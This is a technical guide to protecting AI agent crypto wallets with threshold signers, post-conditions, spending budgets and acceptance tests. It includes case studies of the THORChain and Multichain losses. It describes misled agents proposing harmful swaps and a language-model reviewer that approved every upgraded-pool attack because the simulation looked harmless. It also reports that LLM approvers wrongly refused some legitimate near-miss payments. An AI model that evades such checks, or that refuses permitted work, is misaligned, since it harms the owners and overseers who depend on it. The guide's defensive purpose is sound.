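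Ten other scenarios show why the account must also check what the payee receives. The attacker set a token's transfer fee to zero before the check and raised it to between 30% and 90% afterwards. The wallet sent exactly the simulated amount, so its own balance looked right, but the payee would have received 10% to 70% of it. An independent audit found a related flaw in Ghosh's first version. It counted the intended amount as the payment, so it missed money that the token's fee diverted to the attacker.

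The allowlist and the full method failed on different attacks, so using both would have prevented all 140 harmful scenarios. The combination would still have refused the 20 legitimate trades that the allowlist blocked, which is probably acceptable for an agent that trades through a few known pools.

The test used simple exchange pools and fixed reference prices, so it leaves out much of what happens on a real network. The honest scenarios also don't appear to include ordinary price movements between the check and execution, so the 97.5% pass rate may be too optimistic for busy markets. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift and regards measuring this as the most valuable next step.

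### Review by a language model

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful, and answer "allow" or "deny" for each. The first run gave the model the task and the decoded calls, with known addresses labelled. The second run added the simulated effects.

The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both runs, compared with 93.3% for the full method on the same scenarios. The simulation raised the share of honest transactions the model passed from 85% to 98%, but had a mixed effect on how well it prevented attacks, as the table shows for five scenarios of each type.

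| Attack | Stopped without the simulation | Stopped with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange pool that keeps the money | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pool upgraded after the check | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sandwich attack | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The second row matters most to anyone who plans to use a model as a reviewer. The simulation ran before the attacker upgraded the pool, so its result looked harmless, and the model approved all of these transactions. Five scenarios and one model are too few to measure the effect accurately, but the mistake is easy to understand because the same result would reassure a person too. A builder should tell the reviewer that the simulation shows an earlier state of the blockchain, and identify any contract that can still change.

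The model did well on the sandwich attacks because, before anyone had attacked, it flagged that the agent had set no minimum for the amount it would receive. The guard doesn't assess risk in this way.

A bridge moves tokens to another blockchain, so the wallet sends money and gets nothing back immediately. The calls to the fake bridge looked the same as calls to a real one, and the model allowed all of them. In a separate test with fewer tasks, both models that operated the wallet also proposed a deposit to the fake bridge. The guard refused it because of the loss, but it would refuse a deposit to a genuine bridge for the same reason. A company that uses bridges therefore needs a separate list of approved ones, and the check then depends on the accuracy of that list.

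### Small losses that the policy permits

The full method failed in nine scenarios, all of the same type. The attacker ran a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price, and the misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps through it. Each swap's loss, about 1.8% including the pool's fee, was within the limit. Checking transactions one at a time cannot distinguish these swaps from honest but expensive trades.

The session budget stopped the losses from growing, because the guard refused any swap that could bring total losses above $5,000. The attacker made between $4,530 and $4,760 in the nine scenarios, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 in the same attacks without a guard. In the tenth, the guard refused the first swap because it would have lost too much.

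Cloudflare's agent wallets have the same weakness. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that their spending controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of payments.

The budget also limits honest trading, because it counts ordinary fees and price effects as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine of the other 17, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. When the pools' prices drifted from the guard's fixed reference prices, only 155 passed. An active trader therefore needs up-to-date reference prices and a budget that grows with trading volume.

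Each session starts with a new budget, so an attacker who can restart the agent's session can take another $5,000. Recording these losses in the rolling counter the signers use for spending would prevent this.

The extra $25 allowed in the loss limit lets a transaction worth up to about $25 lose its full value and still pass, as long as the money goes to a contract and the transaction breaks none of the fixed rules. An attacker could take the $5,000 budget in about 200 such transactions. For an agent that usually spends 2 USDC at a time, this allowance should be a few cents.

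### The cost of the checks

Testing the post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas (Ethereum's unit for measuring and charging for computation) to each honest transaction, an increase of 46%. The percentage would be smaller for a more complex trade. With ether at $2,500, the extra gas costs about $0.10 at a low gas price of 1 billionth of an ether per unit, and about $3 at 30 times that price. A company wouldn't pay this to protect a 2 USDC purchase, but it is a small part of the cost of a $10,000 swap.

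The guard took a median of 163 milliseconds to reach a decision. It spent most of that time communicating with the blockchain node, which was on the same machine. A remote node would take longer.

### Combining threshold signers with post-conditions

Ghosh's guard is a single program with a single key. Threshold signers can replace it if the smart-contract account accepts only the group's signature. The signature must cover the calls and the post-conditions together so the coordinator can't remove the conditions.

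The signers don't all have to trust the same simulation. In Ghosh's theorem, the loss limit depends on the proof in step 6 and the account's check at execution, not on whether the simulation was right. One service could simulate the transaction and propose post-conditions, and each signer could repeat the proof with its own copy of the policy, the prices and the losses so far. If the service proposed a minimum of 2 WETH for the swap, the proof would fail and the signers would refuse. If it proposed 5 WETH, the swap would fail at execution. This arrangement follows from the theorem, but Ghosh did not test it.

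Each signer still needs to run its own simulation to find token approvals that remain afterwards and ether that a contract passes on. The signers should all simulate the transaction against the same recent block, or honest signers may get different results. They also need accurate data about that block. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes asking several nodes for the state root, a short fingerprint of the blockchain's stored data, and rejecting the simulation unless they all agree. The software then checks each piece of data against that fingerprint and runs the transaction locally. This prevents a single dishonest node from misleading a signer, though the blockchain can still change after the simulation.

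An attacker who controls enough signers could sign a transaction that steals funds and give it post-conditions that allow anything, so the account should also have fixed limits that the signers can't relax. Safe supports this with Safe Guards, contracts that check a transaction before and after it executes, in addition to the required signatures. MetaMask offers ready-made conditions for delegated wallets, including one that requires a particular token's balance to rise by at least a set amount or fall by no more than a set amount.

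The account must also offer no way to bypass the post-conditions. If the signers' key can call an ordinary "execute" function, a transaction through that function skips every post-condition. Ghosh suggests that the account accept only transactions that go through the checked function.

### Wallets without a smart-contract account

An ordinary account can't test the outcome of its own transactions, so the signers have to rely on limits in the contracts it calls. Most exchange contracts let the sender set a minimum amount to receive and a deadline. In the earlier swap, the signers could require a minimum of 3.9204 WETH and a deadline a minute or two away. They should calculate the minimum from their own price source, because a misled agent may set it to zero, as it did in several of Ghosh's scenarios.

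A minimum output amount protects only one token in one swap, and doesn't stop a hidden second transfer, an approval that a contract uses later, or a token fee that reduces what a payee receives. Without a smart-contract account, the policy therefore has to be stricter about which contracts the agent can call. The safest choice is to allow only contracts that nobody can upgrade and tokens without adjustable fees, and to approve only the exact amount for each trade.

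A company can also use EIP-7702 to give an ordinary account the code of a smart-contract account while keeping its address. The account's private key can still sign ordinary transactions that bypass the new code, so the signers must refuse to sign them.

Some blockchains support post-conditions within a transaction. On Stacks, a sender can specify which token transfers may happen when the transaction executes. Threshold signers there could refuse to sign any transaction without suitable conditions, and the company wouldn't need a special account.

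Ethereum may get a similar feature. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a transaction end with an assertion, which is code that reads all the changes the transaction has made but can't alter anything. If the assertion fails, the network undoes the transaction's main actions but still charges the fee, because attackers could otherwise make the network do large amounts of work without paying.

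The assertion should use minimum amounts and permitted spenders that the signers fixed when they signed. If it looked up a price at the end of the transaction instead, earlier steps could have manipulated that price. The contract that runs the assertion should also not be upgradeable, since a malicious transaction could otherwise replace it before the assertion runs.

The developers of Geth, a program that runs Ethereum nodes, rank the proposal among the most critical security improvements to Ethereum, but *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it as only under consideration for Hegotá, a planned Ethereum upgrade. *Hegotá*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives an unconfirmed date of the second quarter of 2027 for the upgrade. The upgrade is already set to include the new transaction format that assertions require.

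Even then, an assertion controls only the transaction that contains it, so it won't stop a spender from using an earlier token approval, as Forshtat and colleagues warn.

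## Choosing and running the signers

Five key shares on five machines give little protection if one person can log in to all five. In the earlier formulas, c is the number of signers an attacker controls. When several signers have something in common, a single compromise can raise c by more than one.

### What signers can have in common

| Shared by several signers | What one failure can do | How to separate the signers |
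|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its staff, or a court order against it, can control all those signers | Use more than one organization |
| Cloud account | One stolen password opens every machine | Use separate accounts, preferably with different providers |
| Administrator | One person can replace the software or restore key shares | Give no administrator access to t signers |
| Software build | One bug or malicious update affects every check | Use different programs, or install updates on one signer at a time |
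| Source of blockchain data | One false report passes every check | Use different data providers, or run a node for some signers |

A reviewer can list every person, account and supplier that the signers depend on, and count how many signers each could alter or switch off. In a t-of-n wallet, each count must be below t to protect the spending rule and at most n − t to keep the wallet working. Both limits are one signer in a 2-of-3 wallet and two in a 3-of-5 wallet. A 2-of-2 wallet cannot meet the second limit, because losing either signer stops it.

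The market-data company could run one signer itself, pay a custody company to run the second, and have an outside IT firm run the third. All three signers would check the policy.

Software is the hardest part to separate. Lit Protocol's *MPC Threshold Wallets Revisited* describes signers run by separate organizations, with an example threshold of 18 out of 30, but all the signers ran Lit's program. Lit considered it too onerous to have several vendors write equivalent programs, so it relied on outside audits and published code. A small company will probably decide the same, but it can still have each operator build the program from the published source and confirm that the builds match.

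For blockchain data, Lit Protocol advises developers to write the permitted data providers into the program, since a caller who can choose the provider can choose a dishonest one. Several providers should agree exactly on yes-or-no facts. For prices, the program should take the median and refuse to sign if the sources differ too much or too few of them answer.

### Multichain's servers and their single owner

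Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains and split its signing power among several servers. In the Singapore High Court judgment *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Mohamed Faizal (2024) records a customer's claim that Multichain had promised that its servers would be "incapable of one-person control".

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The rest of the team then found they could not log in to the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that the servers were "running under Zhaojun’s personal cloud server account".

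The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* gives the team's account of what followed. In June, engineers used information on Zhaojun's home computer to get access and fix a technical fault. On 7 July, an unknown party moved funds out of the bridge, and the cloud platform recorded a login from Kunming. The court judgment puts the amount at over $127 million. Two days later, Zhaojun's sister moved the remaining assets to wallets she controlled. The Block values them at $220 million, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts them at about $107 million. Police then detained her too, and Multichain shut down.

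The customer, the Fantom Foundation, won about $2.19 million by default because Multichain took no part in the case. The court therefore never tested the claim that one person had control, but Multichain's own statement supports it. Zhaojun's cloud account failed both of the reviewer's tests. The team lost every signer when he was gone, and anyone who got into the account could reach enough key shares to empty the bridge.

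Before depositing money, a company can test whether its signers are independent. Each operator switches off its own signer in turn, and the other operators try to restart it or read its disk. If any of them succeeds, the signers are not independent.

### The THORChain theft

THORChain is a network for exchanging tokens between blockchains. It keeps its funds in vaults and splits each vault's key among computers called validators. Anyone who puts up a large enough deposit can run a validator.

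According to THORChain, a new validator joined on 13 May 2026 with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE, the network's own token. The network assigned the validator at random to one of five vaults. On 15 May, the validator's operator took about $10.7 million from that vault, while the other four lost nothing.

THORChain published the cause in July. The new validator had made signing rounds fail 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little information about the other validators' key shares, until the attacker had enough to rebuild the vault's private key.

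The leak came from an old version of tss-lib that THORChain used. Tss-lib is a threshold-signing library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that implements the GG20 protocol. The old version accepted malformed encryption keys, checked one of the signers' proofs incompletely, and hid a secret value behind a random number that was too small. Binance had fixed two of these weaknesses in August 2023 and the third in 2024.

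THORChain's security team knew of these weaknesses and had judged each too minor for an urgent upgrade. The published attack on the first had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of revealing anything in a signing session. Combining it with the other two weaknesses made the leak reliable, but nobody had described that combination. THORChain was also waiting for a replacement that it had hired Silence Laboratories to build in November 2025, a version of DKLs that can identify a signer who sabotages a session. It was due in the first half of 2026.

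The mistake was to judge the fixes one at a time. A company with three signers should install every security fix to its threshold library, even if nobody knows how to exploit the fault, because it can upgrade far more easily than a network of independent validators. It also shouldn't rely on an attack being difficult. THORChain's team needed two cryptographers and the most advanced AI models available to reproduce the attack, but the models keep improving.

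### Why the checks before signing never ran

Each THORChain validator simulates a payment before signing it and refuses if the payment would leave the vault short of funds. The attacker avoided this check by signing with the rebuilt key on another machine.

The earlier argument about honest signers assumes that fewer than t compromised signers can't learn the key, but in this vault a single compromised signer could. An allowlist, a daily counter or a simulation would also have failed, because no honest signer took part in the final signature. Limits in a smart-contract account would still have applied, which is a strong reason to add them to a wallet with a large balance.

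A second check compares each vault's expected balance with the ledger. If more than 66% of validators report a shortfall above 1%, the network stops trading on that blockchain. The network detected the theft within minutes and halted signing and trading on six blockchains within about 52 minutes. Validator operators then added manual pauses of about an hour each, but the vault's money was already gone.

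### Warning signs and remedies

The operators could have watched for four signs:

- One validator caused a very large share of the failures, averaging one about every four minutes for 60 hours.
- The failures began soon after that validator joined.
- They happened at the same stage of the signing protocol.
- The library lacked fixes that were up to nearly three years old.

THORChain charged the validator small penalties but did not track failures by validator. An agent wallet that signs a few dozen payments a day could use a strict rule. For example, if a machine causes five failures in a day, the other signers could refuse to sign with it until a person has investigated. The honest signers should apply the rule themselves, in case an attacker controls the coordinator. To do this, they need a protocol that identifies which machine caused a failure, which is another reason to use CGGMP21 or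 a DKLs version with that feature.

Automatic punishment can penalize honest signers. *XMR keygen reliability / 1* describes a timing fault in THORChain's key generation that suspended validators that had completed their work. Pausing a signer and alerting a person is therefore safer than removing the signer permanently.

THORChain says its June release patched the library, blocked new deposits to the compromised vault and checked that every validator's key share was intact. In August, THORChain began encrypting key shares on disk, added protections tied to each signing session, and separated harmless warnings from real failures in its reports. *Add keysign-party API and jail-aware TSS signer filtering*, also from THORChain, describes a change that keeps unsafe validators out of new signing work.

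THORChain also plans to replace GG20 with DKLs or a Schnorr-based protocol. It is considering making new validators wait before they join, starting them in smaller vaults, and giving each vault two keys that use different kinds of cryptography. Using two keys would probably have stopped this theft, because the attacker would have had to break both. THORChain will also redesign its bug bounty programme, which it had paused six weeks before the theft because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports.

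The same kinds of mistake recur in other libraries. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* introduces a public guide that sorts them into six categories, which a reviewer could turn into questions for a supplier.

| Category | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Input validation | Does a signer reject every malformed value from the others? |
| Context binding | Could a proof from one session pass in another? |
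| Concurrency and state | Could two sessions use the same signing nonce? |
| Insecure subprotocols | Is each building block safe if a signer cheats? |
| Failure recovery | What can a signer learn by making sessions fail? |
| Adaptive inputs | Can a signer choose its value after seeing the others'? |

### What enclaves and attestation add

An enclave hides a key share from the staff who run the machine. Remote attestation lets outsiders check which program is using the share. The processor hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware. A remote signer verifies that signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hash with the expected program's hash. Comparing hashes without verifying the signature proves nothing, as Lit Protocol's *Quick Verify* warns, because any server can report the expected hash.

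Attestation gives a threshold wallet's owner evidence that a signer at another company runs the policy check. It might also have hindered the THORChain attacker, who needed to run software that broke the protocol's rules. Honest signers could have refused to work with a machine without proof that it was running the official program.

Attestation does not show that the program is correct. An enclave running the old tss-lib would have had the same three weaknesses. Attestation also does not show that the blockchain data reaching the enclave is accurate.

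The hardware can fail as well. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, cloud attestation is insufficient and enclaves' physical security is brittle. In *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin assume in their design that attackers can compromise an enclave. With threshold signing, one broken enclave exposes only one key share, but a flaw in one manufacturer's processors could expose every share kept in them, so fewer than t signers should use the same kind of enclave.

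### Lit Protocol's move to a single enclave

Lit's older threshold network, whose signers ran inside enclaves, combined both defences. Its current service, Chipotle, no longer uses threshold signing and runs each request in one enclave. Lit Protocol's *Overview* explains that an enclave holds a root key and derives the wallets' keys from it, while contracts on Base record who may use them. Lit Protocol says it made the change because coordinating many nodes made signing slower, cost more and was hard to scale.

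The security of a wallet on Chipotle therefore depends on the enclave and on who decides what runs inside it. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* describes how, when an enclave starts, a key service checks its attestation against public lists of approved operating systems, key-service programs, applications and devices. If any item is missing from its list, the enclave gets no keys.

Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* states that two of four keys can approve a new application, and that Lit controls all four. Installing an approved application is a separate step. There is no waiting period, so if Lit's staff approved and installed a version that ignored spending policies, customers would have no time to withdraw their money first. Old versions also stay approved until Lit removes them, so someone with access to the installation system could reinstall one with a known bug.

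Lit's pages are inconsistent about who controls the lists of operating systems and key-service programs. *Upgrade Governance* names the same group of four keys, but *Quick Verify* says that Phala, which supplies the enclave platform, has its own group. A customer should look up the contract's owner on the blockchain.

Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* recommends several approvers and a waiting period for production systems. Customers who run Lit's software themselves can set up both. On the hosted service, Lit counts as a single operator. That is reasonable for a small balance, but it does not give a company independent signers.

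### How often the wallet will be unavailable

Suppose each signer works 99.5% of the time and fails independently of the others. A 2-of-2 wallet needs both signers, so it works 0.995² = 99.0025% of the time and is down for about 87 hours a year.

A 2-of-3 wallet stops only when at least two signers are down together. The probability is

3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ = 0.00007475

which is about 39 minutes a year. The table applies the same method to other groups.

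| Wallet | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One signer | 44 hours |
| 2-of-2 | 87 hours |
| 2-of-3 | 39 minutes |
| 3-of-4 | 78 minutes |
| 3-of-5 | 39 seconds |
| 4-of-5 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Mandatory policy signer and any two of three others | 44 hours |
| The same, with the mandatory share split 2-of-3 | 79 minutes |

A mandatory policy signer accounts for nearly all of that wallet's downtime. Splitting the signer's key share among three machines that all run the policy check removes most of that downtime.

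In practice, signers rarely fail independently. If all three signers in a 2-of-3 wallet use a cloud region that is down 0.1% of the time, the region adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year. A single coordinator that works 99.5% of the time adds about 44 hours. The coordinator never holds the key, so the company can safely run a spare.

### Signing delay

Lit Protocol reports that ECDSA signing takes less than a second on Chipotle. Lit gave the same upper limit for its threshold network, so the two figures don't show how much time the single enclave saves.

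*Revisiting DKLs Threshold ECDSA* (Asharov, 2026) presents a version of threshold signing for two signers in which each party exchanges 0.2 kilobytes after the preparatory work, about 600 times less than in the full protocol. This should help most on slow connections.

A company should measure its own delay from the agent's request to the finished signature, including the policy check and any blockchain lookups. The slowest 1% of payments matter more than the average, because one distant or overloaded signer can hold up the whole group.

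### Refreshing shares and replacing a signer

Refreshing shares regularly protects against slow thefts but does little against fast ones. THORChain normally changes its signing groups about every three days, and the attacker needed only two and a half days.

Monthly refreshes seem reasonable for a company wallet, with an extra refresh whenever an administrator leaves, a machine goes missing or a signer fails repeatedly. In the last case, the company should remove the suspect signer before the refresh so that signer doesn't get a new share.

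An interrupted refresh can leave some signers with new shares and others with incompatible old ones, so each set of shares should have a number. Signers should keep the old set until each has checked its new share against the public key and the group has made a test signature. Under the fix proposed in *XMR keygen reliability / 1*, a validator that missed the end of key generation may similarly adopt the result only if its own data produces exactly the group's key.

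To replace a signer, the company can take these steps after its administrators have approved the change:

1. Count what the new signer has in common with the others.
2. Install the signing program, verify its build or attestation, and load the current policy and spending records.
3. Have at least t existing signers create shares for the new group. The wallet keeps its address.
4. Check the new shares and make a small payment that uses the new signer.
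5. Delete the old shares and their backups, and revoke the old signer's access.

The departing operator may keep a copy of its old share, which is useless without t − 1 others from the same set. If an attacker may have obtained those too, or the library may have leaked them, the company has to create a new key and move the money, not just refresh the shares.

### Recovery after a loss

If a t-of-n wallet loses no more than n − t signers, the remaining signers can create shares for replacements. After a larger loss, the company needs backups of the missing shares or a way to withdraw the funds without the signers. It should rehearse a recovery with a nearly empty wallet, because an untested backup may be incomplete or outdated.

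THORChain (2026) sent its operators a recovery plan with a sensible order. They would install the fixed software, quarantine the compromised vault and check every key share before allowing any signing. They would then change the signing groups and finally reopen trading.

THORChain scheduled the upgrade for 9 June, 25 days after the theft. Trading on Base, BNB and Solana was still halted when the next major release came out in late August. A company that has to pay suppliers should therefore keep a second wallet with a small balance, different signers and different threshold software.

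### Why post-quantum signatures are hard to split

Quantum computers threaten both ECDSA and Schnorr signatures, so blockchains will need new signature types. An owner with an ordinary wallet can then switch to a new key, but a threshold group also needs a new protocol for signing together.

SLH-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures, is built from hashes, which can't be added together the way Schnorr signature shares can. If two signers hash their parts of a secret separately, they can't combine the results into the hash of the whole secret, so they would have to compute that hash jointly while keeping every intermediate value secret. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* describes the overhead as prohibitive and cites a proof that rules out protocols that treat the hash function as a black box.

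ML-DSA, another US standard, uses lattice arithmetic, which is easier to divide among signers. But a signer must discard any signing attempt that would reveal something about its key and try again, and a group must do this without exposing anyone's share. Bitcoin Optech (2025) reports research suggesting that quantum-resistant schemes can support threshold signatures. Custody companies do not yet have products for quantum-resistant threshold signing as mature as those for threshold ECDSA.

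### The dual-gate proposal

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, a July 2026 paper from EternaX Labs, describes a scheme that doesn't split the signature. Each signer has its own ordinary signing key, which can use any signature type. The signers also share sets of one-time secrets called slots. A smart contract releases a payment only if at least t signers have signed their approval and their secret shares combine into a valid number called the seal.

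The seal is k₁·x + k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the slot's secrets and x is a hash of the payment details and the slot's number. Suppose a 2-of-3 group works modulo 23, with k₁ = 3, k₂ = 8 and x = 6. The seal is 3·6 + 8 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23. Signer 1 holds 5 as its share of k₁ and 12 as its share of k₂, and signer 3 holds 9 and 20. After checking the policy, signer 1 computes 5·6 + 12 = 19 and signer 3 computes 9·6 + 20 = 5. Combining these results with the weights from the earlier Shamir example gives 13·19 + 11·5 = 302, which is also 3 modulo 23.

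Each signer reveals its shares for that slot. The contract does not hold the secrets, so it checks the shares by comparing their hash with one recorded at setup. Anyone can then read the shares, so the contract must never accept the same slot twice.

A thief who steals t signing keys still needs the signers' shares to produce a seal, unless those signers have already revealed their shares for a slot that the contract has not yet used up. After discovering a stolen key, the company should freeze all such slots.

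Moving to post-quantum signatures then means replacing each signer's key, one at a time if necessary. If the signers approving a payment use different signature types, the payment is only as secure as the weakest type.

The main drawback is that an ordinary account can't use the scheme, because the output is not a normal signature. The money has to sit in a smart-contract account or behind a hardware security module that holds the complete key. The second option makes the module a single point of failure.

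The scheme also suits rare, large payments better than an agent's frequent, small purchases. A batch of 10,000 slots for 20 signers requires each signer to send about 12 megabytes, and an agent that makes 25 purchases an hour would use up the batch in under 17 days. The published prototype still uses Ed25519 signatures, which are not quantum-resistant, and the paper leaves open how to refresh unused slots without interrupting service.

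A smart-contract account that counts post-quantum signatures from separate signers would be easier to build, but anyone who stole t keys could empty it, and the large signatures would raise its fees. A company holding money for years should choose an account whose signing method it can replace without changing the address. An agent's small working balance can move to a new wallet when the blockchain supports one.

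## Calculating the largest possible loss and testing the limits

Suppose the market-data company keeps 10,000 USDC in its wallet and limits spending to 500 USDC in any 24 hours. As before, the policy caps each payment at 50 USDC and permits three sellers. Three signers each hold a key share and check the policy, and any two can sign. The agent holds only a credential for making requests.

### The most an attacker can take in 24 hours

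The largest possible loss depends on how the signers count spending. They can share one exact total, or each can count only the payments it helps to sign and stop signing at 500. The last two columns show the same wallet with one of the three key shares on the agent's machine.

| The attacker controls | Exact counter | Separate counters | Exact counter, agent holds a share | Separate counters, agent holds a share |
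|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 500 | 750 | 500 | 1,000 |
| The agent and one separate signer | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The agent and two separate signers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The figures for separate counters come from the earlier overspending formula. An attacker can spend 750 USDC by making 15 payments of 50 USDC, with each signer signing ten of them. Lowering each signer's limit to 250 USDC would limit the loss to 500 USDC, even if the attacker also controls one signer.

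The exact counter helps only if the attacker can't change it. If the shared total is stored on the compromised signer's machine, the attacker can empty the wallet in 200 payments of 50 USDC.

When the loss is 1,000 or less, an honest signer has checked every payment, so the money has gone to the three permitted sellers. The attacker profits only if they control one of those sellers, but the company still pays for data it doesn't need. An attacker with two shares can send the whole balance anywhere in one payment.

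Policy administrators are a separate risk. Under the approval rules described earlier, one compromised administrator can freeze the wallet but can't take money. Two can add a thief's address and remove the limits, which puts all 10,000 USDC at risk after 24 hours unless the third administrator cancels the change. If the company lets one administrator change the policy immediately, a thief with that person's login can take as much as a thief with two key shares.

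### The cost of slow detection

The attacker gets a new budget every 24 hours. Suppose the attacker takes over the agent at 18:00 on Friday and the staff notice at 09:00 on Monday. The attacker can spend the full limit at 18:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, for a total of 1,500 USDC with an exact counter or 2,250 with separate counters. If the attacker had also compromised one signer, the total with separate counters would be 3,000. If an exact limit reset at midnight instead, the attacker could spend a fourth budget on Monday morning, for a total of 2,000.

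If nobody notices the attack, the exact limit of 500 delays the loss of the whole balance by 19 days. If the wallet refills automatically, the attacker can keep spending, and the loss can exceed 10,000.

### Acceptance tests

These figures hold only if the controls work, so the company should test the controls before depositing money. It can run the real software and policy on a test network, where tokens are free. Any later test on the live wallet should use one of the company's own addresses as the forbidden recipient, in case the payment goes through.

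In a 2-of-3 wallet, two correct signers block an over-limit payment even if the third is faulty, so a failed payment doesn't show that all three work. Testers should record whether each signer released a signature share, as well as whether the payment failed. The table assumes an exact counter.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Send a forbidden payment directly to each signer | Every signer refuses | The signer relies on a check made elsewhere |
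| Send a hash without its transaction, then with a different transaction | Every signer refuses both | The signer signs things it hasn't checked |
| Request 2 USDC from a key with no policy, then from one with an empty allowlist | Every signer refuses both | The engine treats a missing rule as permission |
| Spend 460 USDC, then send ten requests for 30 USDC at once | Exactly one payment succeeds | The signers don't reserve the amount before signing |
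| Spend 500 USDC just before midnight and request 2 USDC just after | Every signer refuses | The limit follows the calendar day instead of a rolling window |
| Remove a recipient, leave one signer on the old policy, and request a payment to that recipient | All three signers refuse | The signer doesn't check that its policy is current |
| Switch off each signer in turn, then two at once | Payments continue with one off and stop with two off | The threshold is wrong, or the wallet depends on one machine |
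| Request key export with the agent's credential, then with one administrator's | The signers refuse both | Someone can take the key and avoid every rule |
| Freeze the wallet during a stream of payments, then restart the signers | Signing stops once two signers have the order, and doesn't resume after the restart | The order doesn't reach the signers, or they keep it only in memory |

With separate counters, several of the ten simultaneous payments may succeed, but the day's total must not exceed 750 USDC. In the freeze test, testers should check when the signers signed each payment, because payments signed before the freeze can still execute. They should also leave one payment waiting for a person's approval, since Wang's design rejects such requests when the owner freezes the agent. The pre-launch checklist from HeyElsa, a vendor of agent software, covers both stopping and resuming.

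*APEX* (2026), a policy system for agents that pay for online services, suggests further tests. Each payment token works once, and the server blocks a reused or forged token and gives the reason. *APEX* calculates the day's spending from settled or consumed payments, so the requests in the budget test must arrive together. A test that waits for each payment to settle would not show whether unfinished payments count toward the budget.

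*TrustBound* adds tests that the spending ledger rejects fractions and true-or-false values given as amounts, and that its totals are correct after a restart. *TrustBound* checks only new entries, so a company that adds such checks to an existing wallet should inspect its old records too. The payment service in *TrustBound* also rejects a signed $200 checkout if separate data sent with it gives the price as $1.

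The testers should also list every function that can produce a signature and try a forbidden payment through each one. *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, the guide to implementation mistakes mentioned earlier, describes a flaw in NEAR's threshold network that shows why. The network had a restricted function that confirmed transactions on other blockchains and a general function that signed anything, and both could use the same key. A caller could therefore get a signature from the general function and present it as a confirmation. NEAR fixed this in February 2026 by assigning each key a single purpose.

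Two more cases from the guide are easy to turn into tests:

- In a library called WSTS, a malicious signer could secretly raise the number of signers needed while the group created its key. Making a small payment with each of the three possible pairs would reveal this before the company deposits money.
- An early version of Silence Laboratories' DKLs library crashed when a signer cheated, without identifying the cheat. The testers can make one signer send a malformed message and confirm that the session ends with an error that names it. Without the name, operators may keep retrying with the attacker.

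### Measuring wrongful refusals

A wallet that refused every payment would pass most of these tests, so the company also needs to measure how often the policy blocks legitimate payments. Attack benchmarks can't measure this rate. Uchibeke declines to estimate it from the APort Vault results because every request in them came from an attack.

The company can test the limits against its own records. Someone who doesn't maintain the policy marks which of last month's purchases were legitimate. The signers then evaluate those purchases in their original order, using the original timestamps, without releasing signature shares. The order matters because an earlier payment can use up the budget for a later one.

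Wang plans to test the engine on 500 legitimate requests and sets a target of at most 5% false positives, counting any request that the engine blocks or sends to a person. Counting both is sensible because both interrupt the agent, but the company should also report them separately, since a person can still approve a referred payment. The 5% target seems too loose for this wallet, because at that rate an agent that makes 100 purchases a day would be interrupted about five times a day.

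Last month's purchases may include few difficult cases, so the company should add near misses, which are legitimate payments that resemble forbidden ones, such as a purchase after a price rise or a retry after a timeout. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a test of approval systems for agents, simulated approvers wrongly blocked none of 97 ordinary tasks, but language models acting as approvers refused 16% of the legitimate near misses. Most of those refusals came from placeholders in the test material, and without them the rate was about 2%. The company should calculate separate rates of wrongful refusal for ordinary payments and near misses, because many easy cases would otherwise hide errors on the difficult ones.

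### How many test payments are enough

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
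|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One wrongful refusal in 300 trials raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. For an agent that makes 100 purchases a day, a rate of 1% means about one wrongful refusal a day, so 300 trials are a reasonable start. Thirty trials are too few. Khan's budget software prevented overspending in all 30 of its trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 11.4% by Khan's slightly stricter formula.

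The trials must also be independent. Uchibeke's 69,297 runs without a forbidden payment would give an upper bound of 0.0043% if each run counted separately. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, and attacks from the same session resemble one another, so Uchibeke uses 3/790, or 0.38%. The company would likewise learn little more from 300 purchases of the same file from the same seller than from one. The test should cover all the sellers and a range of amounts and times of day.

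This kind of sampling works for measuring wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because an attacker looks for a request that gets through. If 1% of forbidden requests passed, an attacker who tried 300 different ones would have a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. The company should choose forbidden requests that test the edges of each rule, and treat any approval as a fault to fix before launch.

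### What to monitor after launch

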